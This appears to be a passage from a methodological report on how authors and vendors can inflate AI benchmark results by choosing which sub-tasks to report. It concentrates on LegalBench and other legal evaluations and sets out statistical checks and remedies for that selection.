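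The choice between the Bonferroni and Fisher counts can matter a lot on real data. In a comparison of two programs that label parts of speech in 23 languages, 11 languages had p-values below 5%. The Bonferroni count was 6, while the Fisher count was 16 because many small differences together were stronger evidence than any of them alone.

A statement such as "the model beats chance on at least 97 of 162 sub-tasks" is protected against the winner's curse, because lucky passes rarely inflate the count. It also has no composition effect, because the 162 still includes the dropped sub-tasks. But it doesn't measure how well the model does on any of them. To calculate the Bonferroni version, a reader needs only the p-values of the reported sub-tasks and the total number tried. The reader can set every missing p-value to 1, which can lower the count but never raise it.

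### Checking a published selection against a random sample

In *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking*, Komiyama and Maehara (2018) consider an author who tests a new algorithm on many datasets and publishes only the best results. They assume that the improvements on different datasets are independent draws from one bell curve, and ask whether that curve's mean is above zero.

They show that requiring more published datasets doesn't prevent false claims. If an author publishes only the best third of a useless algorithm's results, their average stays about the same distance above zero however many datasets there are, while the average needed for significance shrinks as the number grows. An author who can hide more than half of the results can therefore make a useless algorithm look significant more easily with many datasets than with few.

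One remedy is to compare the published average with the best results that pure luck would produce from the same number of datasets, much like sending a guesser through the author's selection rule. Komiyama and Maehara see two drawbacks. The reader has to know how many datasets the author tried, and the test misses many real but modest improvements. They propose an "inspector" who works after publication:

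1. Draw datasets at random from the same population and measure the improvement on each.
2. Subtract the average of this random sample from the published average.
3. Divide the difference by its standard error, which is σ√(1/N_P + 1/N_I). Here σ is the standard deviation of the improvements, N_P is the number of published datasets and N_I is the number the inspector drew.
4. If the result is too large to be plausible under fair selection, conclude that the published datasets were a biased choice.

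They also ask authors to show an improvement of some minimum size, since the inspector can't reliably detect a very small bias.

Their experiment used 66 datasets and two standard classifiers, logistic regression and gradient boosting. They scored each classifier by the share of the gap it closed between the majority baseline and a perfect score. On average, logistic regression scored 0.13 lower than gradient boosting. They then picked the five datasets most favourable to logistic regression, as a dishonest author might. On those five, logistic regression was significantly better by a standard test (p = 0.0026). When an inspector drew five of the 66 datasets at random, the test detected the selection in 959 of 1,000 trials.

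That selection, five datasets out of 66, was extreme, and milder selection is harder to catch. If the mixed model's author publishes the 130 sub-tasks above 50%, an inspector who draws five of the 162 at random will flag the selection only about a third of the time. Drawing 30 raises that to about three-quarters. The assumption of a single bell curve also fits a suite like LegalBench poorly, because its sub-tasks have different metrics and chance levels. An inspector should at least convert the scores to a common scale first.

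The inspector's test responds to the total inflation, so it can't separate the winner's curse from the composition effect. Neither effect biases the random sample's own average, which estimates the average for the full suite. With 30 sub-tasks, that estimate would typically be about two points off for the mixed model. The inspector needs the full list of sub-tasks and either the model or its complete results, but doesn't need to know how many sub-tasks the author tried.

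### Selecting on one half of the questions and scoring on the other

Authors can avoid the winner's curse by using a random half of the questions to select sub-tasks and the other half to score the model on them.

An ordinary significance test is valid on the second half. For the pure guesser, about 72 sub-tasks would be selected using the first half, leaving 50 questions in each for scoring, and an average above about 51.4% on those questions would count as evidence of real ability. Like retesting on new questions, splitting does not remove the composition effect. The mixed model would average 69.8% on the second half, 4.1 points above its average for the full suite.

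To trust the result, a reader needs to know that the author fixed the list before looking at the second half. If the author tries several splits and reports the best one, the winner's curse returns. Splitting removes the winner's curse even if the reader doesn't know how many sub-tasks the author tried, but the reader needs that number to judge how much of the suite the score covers.

Splitting the data also leaves fewer observations for both selection and estimation. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on choosing the best treatment in an experiment, notes that this can lead to a worse choice and widens the confidence interval. Cross-fitting recovers some of the lost precision by swapping the halves and averaging the two results. The two halves may produce different lists of sub-tasks, however, so the average describes the selection procedure and not one fixed list.

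Zhang and colleagues measured the error from splitting when choosing prompts for 11 open models on MMLU-Pro's law questions. They compared each reporting method with a reference score that averages over the shortlisted prompts, giving better ones slightly more weight. When random search generated the prompts, the winning prompt's score on the questions used to select it was 1.9 points too high on average. A single split was off by 2.2 points in one direction or the other, no better than not splitting. Averaging over ten splits reduced the error to 1.4 points. Part of each error arises because the reference score is an average over prompts rather than the score of a single winner, so these figures are better for comparing the methods than for measuring the winner's curse.

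An author can instead keep all the questions and subtract an estimate of the inflation, as Xu and colleagues do for leaderboards. They repeatedly draw a smaller random sample of a benchmark's questions, rank the models on it, and measure how far the winner's score in the sample exceeds its score on the whole benchmark. They then scale this excess to the benchmark's full size and subtract it from the top score. In their split-half check, the correction reduced the 2.38-point gap to 0.73. An author could do the same for sub-tasks by resampling the questions and reapplying the selection rule each time. Like splitting, this would address only the winner's curse. Xu and colleagues list selective reporting as a separate bias that their correction doesn't cover.

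### When the number of attempts is unknown

Authors who drop sub-tasks may not say how many they tried. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, study a similar problem, in which developers privately test several variants of a model and submit the best. They calculate how many variants a developer could have tried before the model's lead stopped being statistically significant. On one large public leaderboard, 391 of the 394 leads between neighbouring models weren't significant even if the developer had tried only one variant.

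For a single reported sub-task, dividing 5% by its p-value gives the largest number of sub-tasks the author could have tried and still have the score pass a Bonferroni correction.

| Correct out of 100 two-way questions | Most sub-tasks the author can have tried |
|---|---|
| 59 | 1 |
| 62 | 4 |
| 65 | 28 |
| 68 | 244 |
| 70 | 1,273 |

Hidden variants of one model tend to get the same questions right, which limits how much a developer gains from trying many of them. Yang and Chen estimate that the best of 27 variants can require the same statistical threshold as the best of 5 to 19 unrelated attempts, depending on how similar the variants are. Sub-tasks with separate questions each count as a separate attempt, because luck on one has little to do with luck on another.

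For a public suite, a reader can assume the author tried every sub-task and correct for that many attempts. A score of 65 on one LegalBench sub-task wouldn't be significant after correcting for all 162, but a score of 68 would. If the author may also have tried ten prompts on each sub-task, there were up to 1,620 attempts, and the threshold rises to 71.

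## Experiments that re-score complete results on chosen subsets

A researcher who has every system's score on every sub-task can measure how far selection could distort a conclusion by averaging scores over different subsets and comparing each result with the result for the full set. The main studies of this kind come from outside law, and most call the individual tests datasets or tasks instead of sub-tasks.

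### A bad method that wins 20 times out of 20

The UCR Time Series Archive is a public collection of datasets for classifying time series, such as heartbeat recordings. Dau, Bagnall and colleagues used it in *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) to show that a bad method can look good. The archive's simplest baseline compares a new series point by point with the training examples and copies the label of the closest match. Dau and colleagues devised a rival method that does the same thing but first deletes the first quarter of every series.

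They then wrote a mock extract from a paper, reporting the new method's results on 20 datasets. The method's error rate was lower than the baseline's on all 20, by 0.8 to 6.8 percentage points and by 2.7 on average. All the numbers were real. If the two methods were equally good, the new one would win on all 20 by luck about once in a million tries.

The archive had 85 datasets at the time. If only improvements of at least one point count as wins, the method won on 19 datasets and lost or drew on the other 66. The mock extract therefore included all 19 wins, plus one improvement of less than a point. Twenty datasets drawn at random would have included four or five wins on average. The losses were generally larger than the wins, and on one dataset of medical images the error rate rose by 23 points.

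Dau and colleagues concede that a real paper would have to explain the method, and that readers would find it too simple to be convincing. But they argue that many methods that are more elaborate are also a little better on a few datasets and a lot worse on most. Their demonstration covers only one method, so it doesn't show how many others would benefit from reporting only chosen datasets.

They also quote three published papers that used 22, 11 and 48 of the archive's datasets without explaining why. They say an outsider has essentially no way to know whether the researchers chose the datasets before or after seeing the results, though they don't accuse anyone of cherry-picking. From about 2006 to 2011, researchers who wanted to download the archive first had to promise informally that they would test on every dataset, and some of them still tested on only a few.

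### How many methods can come first

Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, compared seven classical statistical forecasting methods and six neural networks on 13 standard datasets covering subjects such as tourism and traffic. They ranked the 13 methods by forecasting error on dataset subsets of different sizes and looked for the subsets that most favoured each method. There are 715 ways to choose four datasets out of 13.

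With four datasets, the number they say most studies report, six of the 13 methods (46%) came first on at least one subset and 10 (77%) came in the top three. With three datasets, seven methods could come first and 12 could reach the top three. With six datasets, 10 methods could still reach the top three.

Two of these potential winners, the neural networks Informer and TCN, ranked anywhere from first to last on individual datasets. An author could still present Informer as the best method on as many as five well-chosen datasets, and TCN on as many as six. ETS, a classical method, was much steadier and shared the best median rank over the full collection.

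Roque and colleagues also report that going from three datasets to six cuts the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40%. If "risk" here means the share of methods that some subset would put first, the number of such methods falls from seven to about four. This risk assumes an author is free to search for the most favourable datasets, so it doesn't measure the share of published winners that are wrong. Their definition of cherry-picking is also broader than the one used here, because it includes choosing unrepresentative datasets at random. An author who chose at random would pick a misleading subset less often than one who searched for it.

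The datasets are also less varied than they look, because eight of them are monthly, quarterly or yearly parts of three larger collections. A subset of four could easily include several closely related datasets.

### The Benchmark Lottery

Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, similarly took the scores of 55 language models on SuperGLUE, an older suite of eight language-understanding sub-tasks, and ranked the models on different combinations of sub-tasks. The 70 possible sets of four sub-tasks produced six different winners. The order of the top three or top five models varied much more, and almost 60 of the 70 sets gave orders that differed from one another.

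Still, 49 of the 55 models never came first on any set of four sub-tasks, so only 11% could win, compared with 46% in the forecasting study. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because four sub-tasks are half of SuperGLUE and each model had many more rivals, but they suggest that selection has limits. In a smaller comparison of about ten model designs, the top five changed between combinations, but three designs never made the top five in any combination Dehghani and colleagues list. Selection can make a good model look like the best one, but it can't do much for a model that is weak everywhere. The truncation method in the UCR demonstration was bad overall, but selection could still make it look good because it had 19 real wins to pick from.

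Leaving out just one sub-task can change the winner. Dehghani and colleagues also re-scored Long Range Arena, a suite for models that process long inputs, using five of its sub-tasks.

| Sub-tasks averaged | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | BigBird | Transformer | Longformer |
| Without text classification | BigBird | Transformer | Longformer |
| Without document retrieval | BigBird | Transformer | Longformer |
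| Without path-finding | Transformer | BigBird | Longformer |
| Without calculations on nested lists | Sparse Transformer | Performer | BigBird |

The Sparse Transformer isn't in the top three when all five sub-tasks count, but an author who wanted to promote it would only have to omit the nested-list sub-task.

Rankings can exaggerate instability, because two models may swap places over a tiny difference in score. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) gives an extreme example, in which removing two carefully chosen votes from the 57,477 human votes between pairs of chatbots changes the leaderboard's top-ranked model. Changing the winner takes the removal of 38 votes if the second-placed model is left out of the leaderboard, and 63 if the models in second to fifth place are left out. A change of winner is therefore more worrying when the full table shows a clear gap between the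 systems. Counts of possible winners, like those in the forecasting and SuperGLUE studies, don't show how large the gaps were.

The way a leaderboard combines sub-task scores also affects how easily it can be manipulated. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) studied a different kind of manipulation, in which a developer trains a model on some of the sub-tasks used to test it. They calculated how many sub-tasks the developer would need to train on to put the model first. On BIG-Bench Hard, a suite of 24 reasoning sub-tasks, the median for 4,507 models was 13 sub-tasks when the leaderboard used the ordinary average. The median was 22 when it used the mean win rate, which is the average share of rivals that a model beats on each sub-task. On MMLU, a multiple-choice suite with 57 subjects, the medians were 16 with the ordinary average and 44.5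 with the mean win rate.

A very large gain on one sub-task can offset several small deficits in an ordinary average. The amount one sub-task can add to a model's win rate is capped, because the model can't do better than beat all its rivals. For the same reason, dropping one terrible score probably helps an ordinary average more than a win rate, though Gordienko and colleagues didn't test this.

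### Larger and better-tuned comparisons

In the older studies, a method may have done badly on some datasets because nobody adjusted its settings for them. The ranking would then depend on the choice of datasets partly because of careless testing. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) compared ten algorithms that learn to control robots or play games from recorded data, using 114 datasets. It largely removed this problem by giving most pairings of algorithm and dataset between 150 and 200 training runs with different settings.

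Tuning changed the rankings, but even after tuning, no algorithm was best on every dataset, and subsets as large as established suites gave conflicting rankings. Careless testing therefore can't explain all of the instability. Some algorithms are better suited to some datasets, so an author can find a favourable subset even when every individual result is sound.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) reports results for seven AI models on 100 software-engineering tasks, with five runs per task. Scores barely changed between runs, and most of the uncertainty came from the choice of tasks. An error bar based only on reruns would therefore be too narrow.

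Small subsets are much less misleading when they aren't picked for favourable results. Gusev and Zaytsev (2026), in *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, drew random subsets of 2 to 20 datasets from a table of 112. The rankings of 35 time-series classifiers on these subsets had an average correlation of about 0.92 with the ranking on all 112, where 1 means an identical order.

### When more tasks make a leaderboard reliable

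The forecasting study suggests testing on more datasets. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, examined when this kind of remedy works for AI agents. An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and carries out its actions. Hardy and colleagues analysed about 31,000 task attempts from 22 agent benchmarks and estimated how much of the variation in success came from the models, tasks, scaffolds and the interactions between them.

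For one benchmark, they calculate the reliability of a ranking of models as

R = M / (M + T/n_t + S/n_s + E/(n_t × n_s))

M is the variance due to lasting differences between models. T is the variance due to some models being better at particular tasks, and S is the variance due to some models working better with particular scaffolds. E is the remaining variance, n_t is the number of tasks and n_s is the number of scaffolds. When R is close to 1, the ranking would be much the same with other tasks and scaffolds of the same kind.

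Adding tasks reduces the terms that contain n_t but leaves S/n_s unchanged. If M and S are both 1, T is 2 and E is 3.3, reliability is 0.64 with 50 tasks and two scaffolds. An unlimited number of tasks would raise it only to 0.67, while keeping the 50 tasks and adding two more scaffolds would raise it to 0.77.

The real benchmarks show the same pattern. On the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of agent results, the reliability of model rankings ranged from 0.148 to 0.841. Adding unlimited similar tasks would raise reliability by at most 0.097. On Online-Mind2Web, which tests web browsing, it would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. Rankings of fixed combinations of model and scaffold were much more reliable, from 0.935 to 0.994, because a model's advantage with a particular scaffold then counts as a real difference between systems.

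For ranking models on agent tasks in general, using more benchmarks helps more than using more tasks. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine benchmarks, rather than taking them all from one, would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. About 14 tasks from each benchmark would be enough to reach 0.71. An author who needs to save money is therefore usually better off cutting tasks from every benchmark before dropping whole benchmarks.

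These figures are projections from a statistical model, and the data on scaffolds are limited because each of the nine benchmarks had only two or three. For example, the estimate of how well two scaffolds would agree on the ranking of models on Online-Mind2Web is 0.151, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577. The formula also assumes that nobody chose the tasks for their results, so even a reliability of 0.99 does not protect against an author who deletes the tasks where their system lost.

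### From possible to actual selection

Re-scoring a complete table shows how far an author could mislead readers by searching for the best subset, but not how often authors do this. For example, the finding that six forecasting methods could each come first on some set of four datasets would be the same however many authors in the field cherry-pick.

Published papers offer some indirect evidence. *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (Ebiele, Bendechache and Brennan, 2026) reviewed 28 papers on feature selection, which means choosing a model's input variables, and recorded how often each new method beat all the older methods in its paper. In the five papers from before 2010, which used 3.4 datasets on average, the new methods won on every dataset. In papers from the 2020s, which used 11 datasets on average, they won on 68.5% of datasets.

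Cherry-picking could produce this pattern, because it is easier to find three favourable datasets than eleven. But the average number of older methods in the comparison also rose, from 2.6 to 7.7, and it is harder to beat eight methods than three. The older methods may also have improved as the field matured. The numbers of datasets, older methods and new methods together explained only a third of the variation in win rates, so the review can't establish how much selection took place.

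Researchers often can't re-score results for commercial AI models because so many are missing. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, collected developers' published scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks and could fill only 10.3% of the table. A blank may mean that the developer never ran the test or ran it and didn't publish the score. In the same study, the full pool of benchmarks was somewhat better than a hand-picked suite of ten at predicting how models would rank on benchmarks left out of the calculation, with an average correlation of 0.84 against 0.80 in the stricter of two comparisons.

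Most of these studies measure which system scores higher, whereas dropping sub-tasks at or below chance inflates a system's own score. A subset can put systems in nearly the right order and still give a poor idea of how good each one is. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) used subsets of tasks to predict agents' results on eight full benchmarks. With the best selection methods, the correlation between predicted and actual rankings stayed between 0.90 and 0.96 under every kind of check. But the share of the variation in actual scores that the predictions explained fell from 0.90 to 0.54 in the least favourable check.

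A law firm deciding whether a model is accurate enough to use needs its actual score, which a correct ranking doesn't provide. Cherry-picking is also easier when a model only has to beat chance than when a forecasting method has to beat 12 competitors, because the author only needs sub-tasks where the model scored above chance, and even the pure guesser had plenty of those.

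## Which sub-tasks legal evaluations report

None of the legal evaluations discussed below reports keeping only the sub-tasks on which a model beat chance. This is weak evidence that nobody does it, since an author who did might not mention it. The closest documented practices are testing on part of a suite, picking sub-tasks that suit a particular system, leaving out sub-tasks that don't distinguish between models, and letting vendors withhold results. Only some of these choices depend on the scores, but all of them affect what a published average means.

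### One name for many sets of sub-tasks

A score labelled "LegalBench" can cover the whole suite or only a small subset of its sub-tasks. Chen and colleagues used all 162 for the Thomson models. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) used a stratified random sample of 15, drawn separately from several groups so that each was represented. The random seed was fixed so that others could repeat the draw.

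A random sample of 15 sub-tasks doesn't favour any model, but it is imprecise. The mixed model in the earlier examples could do 102 sub-tasks and guessed on 60. Its average over 15 randomly drawn sub-tasks would typically be about three points away from its full average. Readers can also miss that only a sample was used. Khanmohammadi and colleagues describe their benchmark as built from "full datasets" and list 21,167 questions under LegalBench, out of about 91,000 in the whole suite, with the details in an appendix.

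They also removed about 6.5% of the models' outputs, mainly because they were empty or stuck in a loop. Across the six test datasets, this left 98% of the questions for QwQ-32B but only 85% for the much smaller Phi-4-mini. They wanted to predict when a model's answer is right, and an empty output has no answer to judge. But calculating accuracy from the remaining outputs would raise the smaller model's score more, because more of its failures are missing.

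Han, Benamara and Zaraté (2026), in *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models*, chose five LegalBench sub-tasks by inspection to cover different areas of law and answer formats. They took 525 questions on trademarks, judicial ethics, contract law, court decisions and privacy policies. Ten pairs of law students then wrote and weighted criteria for a good answer. Han and colleagues discarded 12 of the 20 sets of criteria as invalid or inconsistent, which left 60 questions from four sub-tasks and none on privacy policies.

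That filter depended on the students' work and not on any model's score, so it isn't cherry-picking as defined here. It may still have changed how difficult the test was, since people probably answer clear questions more consistently. The final set is also very small, with only 60 questions. The study's best method raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 73.3% to 81.7%, a difference of five questions.

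Stanford's general-purpose leaderboard uses a small set of named LegalBench sub-tasks. Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) introduced the leaderboard in *HELM Lite* as a lightweight successor to a much larger evaluation. The project stores its results by sub-task. For example, a folder published by Stanford NLP (2024) holds only one model's answers to the trademark sub-task. The folders show which sub-tasks the project ran, which a single LegalBench score doesn't.

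Licences are another reason to use only part of LegalBench. The suite combines datasets from many sources with different terms of use, and its documentation, as copied on Ecosyste.ms, shows how to select sub-tasks by licence. A company that selects sub-tasks this way before running its model has a predefined subset.

Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, publishes a LegalBench leaderboard covering 149 models and model settings. The company describes the suite's six types of reasoning but doesn't say how many of the 162 sub-tasks it runs. Several models appear both there and in Chen and colleagues' results, often with different scores. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scores 86.0 on the leaderboard and 82.3 in Chen and colleagues' tests, while Claude Haiku 4.5's scores differ by only about half a point. Different sub-tasks could explain these gaps, but so could different prompts or reasoning settings.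 Whatever the cause, a developer that compared its own score from one source with a rival's from the other could gain or lose several points.

### Three chosen sub-tasks and six random ones

*Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) contains the clearest legal example of how much the choice of sub-tasks matters. The researchers tested a product of their own company, Aethis, so they had a commercial interest in the result.

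The product answers a legal question in two steps. A language model first reads the facts and fills in a set of fields, such as whether someone made a statement outside court. Ordinary software then applies a legal rule to those fields, and always gives the same answer for the same entries. Aethis had prepared the rules from LegalBench's task descriptions. Simpson and colleagues compared this system with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 and with GPT-5.4, all of which answered the questions directly. These models received LegalBench's standard prompts, which contain five or six worked examples.

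The first three sub-tasks were hearsay, personal jurisdiction (whether a court has power over a defendant) and "J.Crew blockers" (clauses in loan agreements that stop a borrower from moving valuable assets out of its lenders' reach). Each depends on a rule with several conditions, which is what the product is designed for. Simpson and colleagues say they chose the three because they suited the product.

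Simpson and colleagues then drew six more sub-tasks at random from 153 candidates, using two fixed seeds, and committed to the selection before looking at the task descriptions. Most of the six involve deciding whether a single clause or passage is of a certain kind, so they expected the product to have a smaller advantage. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Sub-task | Chosen | Questions | Aethis | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
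|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay | For fit | 47 | 95.7 | 74.5 | 83.0 | 85.1 |
| Personal jurisdiction | For fit | 25 | 96.0 | 96.0 | 92.0 | 96.0 |
| J.Crew blocker | For fit | 27 | 100 | 59.3 | 96.3 | 92.6 |
| Promise not to sue | At random | 154 | 97.4 | 96.1 | 96.8 | 53.9 |
| Identifying confidential information | At random | 55 | 87.3 | 85.5 | 83.6 | 36.4 |
| Notice of compelled disclosure | At random | 71 | 98.6 | 100 | 100 | 50.7 |
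| Health-related legal problems | At random | 113 | 94.7 | 92.0 | 87.6 | 49.6 |
| Liquidated damages | At random | 110 | 95.5 | 97.3 | 95.5 | 71.8 |
| Privacy policies: special audiences | At random | 347 | 93.4 | 91.9 | 92.5 | 66.9 |

The product leads the Claude models by up to 41 points on the chosen sub-tasks. On the random sub-tasks, Simpson and colleagues report that it usually leads them by 1 to 3 points, though results on single sub-tasks range from 1.8 points behind to 7.1 ahead. When every question in a group counts equally, the product leads Sonnet 4.6 by 21.2 points on the chosen sub-tasks and 0.9 on the random ones. It leads Opus 4.7 by 8.1 points on the chosen sub-tasks and 1.5 on the random ones.

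They used McNemar's test to check whether these leads could be luck. The test counts only questions that one system got right and the other got wrong. If the two systems are equally good, each such question is like a coin toss. On the random sub-tasks, the product alone was right on 22 questions and Sonnet 4.6 alone on 14 (p = 0.24). The counts against Opus 4.7 were 26 and 13 (p = 0.053). Neither lead is statistically significant. The lead over GPT-5.4 remained significant, but mostly because GPT-5.4 responded badly to the prompts.

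The study's headline result pools all nine sub-tasks and shows the product performing significantly better than every model (p ≤ 0.003). But the three chosen sub-tasks strongly influence the comparison with Sonnet 4.6. They contain 99 of the 949 questions and account for 21 of the 29 extra questions the product got right.

Simpson and colleagues say they chose the three sub-tasks for the structure of their rules, so they didn't necessarily choose them based on results. But choosing sub-tasks that a system should be good at can raise its average in the same way as dropping those it turns out to be bad at. Simpson and colleagues also added a random sample, much as the "inspector" proposed by Komiyama and Maehara would, so readers can see how far the advantage extends. The results still support the narrower claim that the product helps with rules that have several conditions, but with only 99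 questions on three sub-tasks, the size of that advantage is uncertain.

While preparing their rules for the three chosen sub-tasks, Simpson and colleagues adjusted the product's hints using all the test questions. They later reported scores on half of those questions, which they had already seen. For the random sub-tasks, they adjusted the hints on one half of the questions and scored the other half once. Tuning on the test questions could therefore explain part of the difference between the two groups.

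The 153 candidates were the 162 LegalBench sub-tasks minus nine that Aethis had already set up. Only three of those nine appear in the results. Aethis may not have scored the other six, so their absence isn't evidence that anyone withheld results. A list of those six, with any scores, would show whether any were.

### What a filter would do to GPT-5.4's average

Simpson and colleagues published every score, so we can calculate what a selective author could have reported for GPT-5.4. The calculation below is our own, and they did not filter the scores in this way.

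| Rule | Sub-tasks kept | Plain average |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 9 | 67.0% |
| Drop scores of 50% or below | 7 | 73.9% |
| Drop scores not significantly above 50% | 5 | 82.5% |

All nine sub-tasks have two possible answers, so chance is 50%. The first filter removes the sub-tasks on confidential information and health. The second also removes those on promises not to sue and compelled disclosure, because a guesser would score at least as well 19% and 50% of the time, respectively. The other five would pass even after a Bonferroni correction for nine tests. As in the artificial examples, the stricter filter gives the higher average.

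The increase of 15.5 points is larger than in any of those examples, partly because scores on nearly half of the nine sub-tasks are at or near chance. It also changes how GPT-5.4 compares with other models. Over all nine sub-tasks, Opus 4.7 averages 91.9% and Sonnet 4.6 averages 88.1%. GPT-5.4 trails Sonnet 4.6 by 21 points on its full average but by less than 6 points on its filtered one.

The looser filter is also very sensitive to single answers. GPT-5.4 answered 36 of the 71 questions on compelled disclosure correctly. With one more mistake, its score would have dropped to 49.3%, the filter would have removed the sub-task, and the reported average would have risen from 73.9% to 77.7%. One more correct answer on health would have restored that sub-task and lowered the average to 70.9%.

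### When a chance-level score comes from the prompt

GPT-5.4's low scores come from a bias towards one answer. On the sub-task about promises not to sue, it answered "yes" to 304 of the 308 questions in the full test set. About half of the correct answers are "yes", so its accuracy was close to 50%. Simpson and colleagues found a similar bias on four of the other random sub-tasks but not on the three they chose.

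They then tried a simpler prompt on the first of these sub-tasks, with the rule, the clause and the question but no worked examples. GPT-5.4's score on the same 154 questions rose from 53.9% to 92.9%, and its share of "yes" answers fell from 98.7% to 45.5%. This change alone would raise the model's average over the nine sub-tasks from 67.0% to 71.3%. The Aethis product still had seven more correct answers.

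A score near chance therefore doesn't show that a model lacks the ability. An author who dropped this sub-task because the model "can't do it" would have misjudged the model and hidden a problem users could run into. Simpson and colleagues tested the simpler prompt on only one sub-task, so the other four may not improve as much.

The bias also makes the 50% cut-off less meaningful, because a model that nearly always answers "yes" scores roughly the share of questions whose correct answer is "yes". This could explain why GPT-5.4 got 36.4% on confidential information and 66.9% on privacy policies. The privacy-policy score passes both filters but may be little better than always giving the same answer. A filter based on balanced accuracy would be more likely to exclude such a score.

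Prompts and settings may also help explain why the rankings differ so much between sources. GPT-5.4 scores 86.0 on Vals AI's leaderboard, ahead of Opus 4.7 (85.3) and Sonnet 4.6 (82.1), but it is more than 20 points behind both on the nine sub-tasks that Simpson and colleagues tested. Vals AI ran GPT-5.4 at a very high reasoning setting, which gives the model more time to work through each question.

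### Where chance-level scores still matter

The best models now do well on most of LegalBench. On 1 October 2026, Claude Fable 5 led Vals AI's leaderboard with 88.6%, and 91 of the 149 entries scored at least 80%. Vals AI calls the suite "largely saturated" as a single number, meaning the total score barely separates the leading models. It finds larger differences between types of reasoning. The best models score about 92% on issue-spotting and drawing conclusions, but none scores above 84% on rhetorical understanding.

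Models with averages this high can have only a few sub-tasks at chance, so dropping them would raise the average only slightly. But when scores are so close together, a small gain may be enough to change the ranking. For example, if the fourth-placed model, at 87.4%, scored 50% on six of 162 equally weighted sub-tasks, leaving those six out would raise its average to 88.8% and put it first.

Filtering could have a much larger effect on lower-scoring entries. Seven score below 55%, including the small models GPT-5 Nano (50.1%) and Mistral 7B (53.8%). Some of these scores may reflect badly formatted answers, which also lowered small models' scores in LegalBench's original tests. Specialised models can also lose general legal ability. Ling 3.0 Flash scores 79.7%, while Ling 3.0 Flash Fin, a variant whose name suggests a focus on finance, scores 68.7%.

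Languages other than English are the other main case. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026) tested nine models on court decisions from France, the Netherlands, Poland, the Czech Republic and Lithuania. The tasks include naming the type of court and predicting the outcome of a case. Each combination of task and country is a "cell", which corresponds to a sub-task in this report. In most cells, four smaller models (3 to 12 billion parameters) scored 3 to 21 points below the average of seven larger ones.

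In the hardest test, models predict the outcome of a French case from its facts, choosing from seven possible outcomes. Always choosing the most common one would be right 32% of the time. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5, scored 44.2%, and at least one other model scored below 32%. Ovcharov didn't test any GPT or Gemini models, so stronger results may be possible.

Because the number and mix of answers vary between cells, Ovcharov compares cells mainly by Cohen's kappa. In the cell on the subject of Lithuanian cases, one answer is correct for 59% of the documents, and five of seven models had lower accuracy than that. Reporting only cells above the majority baseline would exclude this one for most of the models. Yet all seven had kappas between 0.36 and 0.47, so they could tell the subjects apart to some extent.

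Ovcharov also leaves one cell out of every comparison. All the Czech decisions in the court-type task came from the Constitutional Court, so every document had the same correct answer and every model scored 100%. Kappa can't be calculated for this cell because the observed agreement and the agreement expected by chance are both 1, which makes the formula zero divided by zero. Ovcharov still reports the cell. The exclusion depends only on the answer key, so it would apply to any model. It also lowers the models' averages, since a model that averaged 70% on the other twelve classification cells would average 72.3% with this one included.

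Beating chance doesn't always require legal ability. One task was to say which of two forms a Dutch decision took. Ovcharov wrote a simple program that looks for each form's name near the start of the document, and it was right 96% of the time because the documents often contain the name of their form. The model Qwen3 32B scored 99.8%, but when Ovcharov hid the names, its score fell to 52.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Claude Sonnet 5 lost only 0.1 points on the same documents, so it didn't depend on the names.

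An author who filters out sub-tasks at chance will keep sub-tasks like this one, because models score so high on them. The filtered average then gives more weight to questions that contain their own answers. Six of the 13 classification cells had this problem to some degree. In most of those six, hiding the names significantly lowered most models' scores.

Dropping low scores can also hide scoring errors. In an earlier version of the study, the scoring program marked Czech answers as wrong if they were written with their proper accents. Scores for naming the form of a Czech decision ranged from 0.3% to 74.8%, and Ovcharov had concluded that models couldn't understand the categories without examples. With the error fixed, the same models scored between 69.8% and 93.1%. If Ovcharov had dropped these results because they were low, there would have been less reason to look for the error.

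A faulty answer key can also cause low scores. In the task on the form of French decisions, 165 documents (21% of the total) carried a catch-all label meaning "other". Most of them were ordinary judgments, and each model classified between 109 and 122 of them that way. No model matched the official label on more than 2.4% of the 165. Ovcharov reports the models' scores with and without these documents, so readers can see how much the label affects the results.

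### Vendors that choose their own tests

Law firms usually buy finished products, not bare models, and have few independent tests of them. The first Vals Legal AI Report, published in February 2025 as one of Vals AI's *Industry Reports*, compared four products with lawyers on seven tasks. Law firms supplied the questions. Each vendor could choose its tasks and, until publication, withdraw from any of them or from the whole study.

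Several vendors used that right. Harvey withdrew from the task of doing research in EDGAR, the US regulator's database of company filings. vLex withdrew its product, Vincent AI, from the task of writing chronologies. LexisNexis withdrew from three tasks after Vals AI had written the report, and its product doesn't appear in the results. Vals AI doesn't give the vendors' reasons or say whether they had seen their scores, so the withdrawals aren't evidence of cherry-picking. But the terms allow a vendor to remove a bad result.

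Vals AI publishes a table showing which vendors took part in, declined or withdrew from each task. Only one product, Vecflow's Oliver, remained in the EDGAR task, where it scored 55.2% against the lawyers' 70.1%. Vendors that declined or withdrew may have avoided a low score. If Harvey had stayed in and matched Oliver's score, its average would have fallen from 77.5% to 74.3%.

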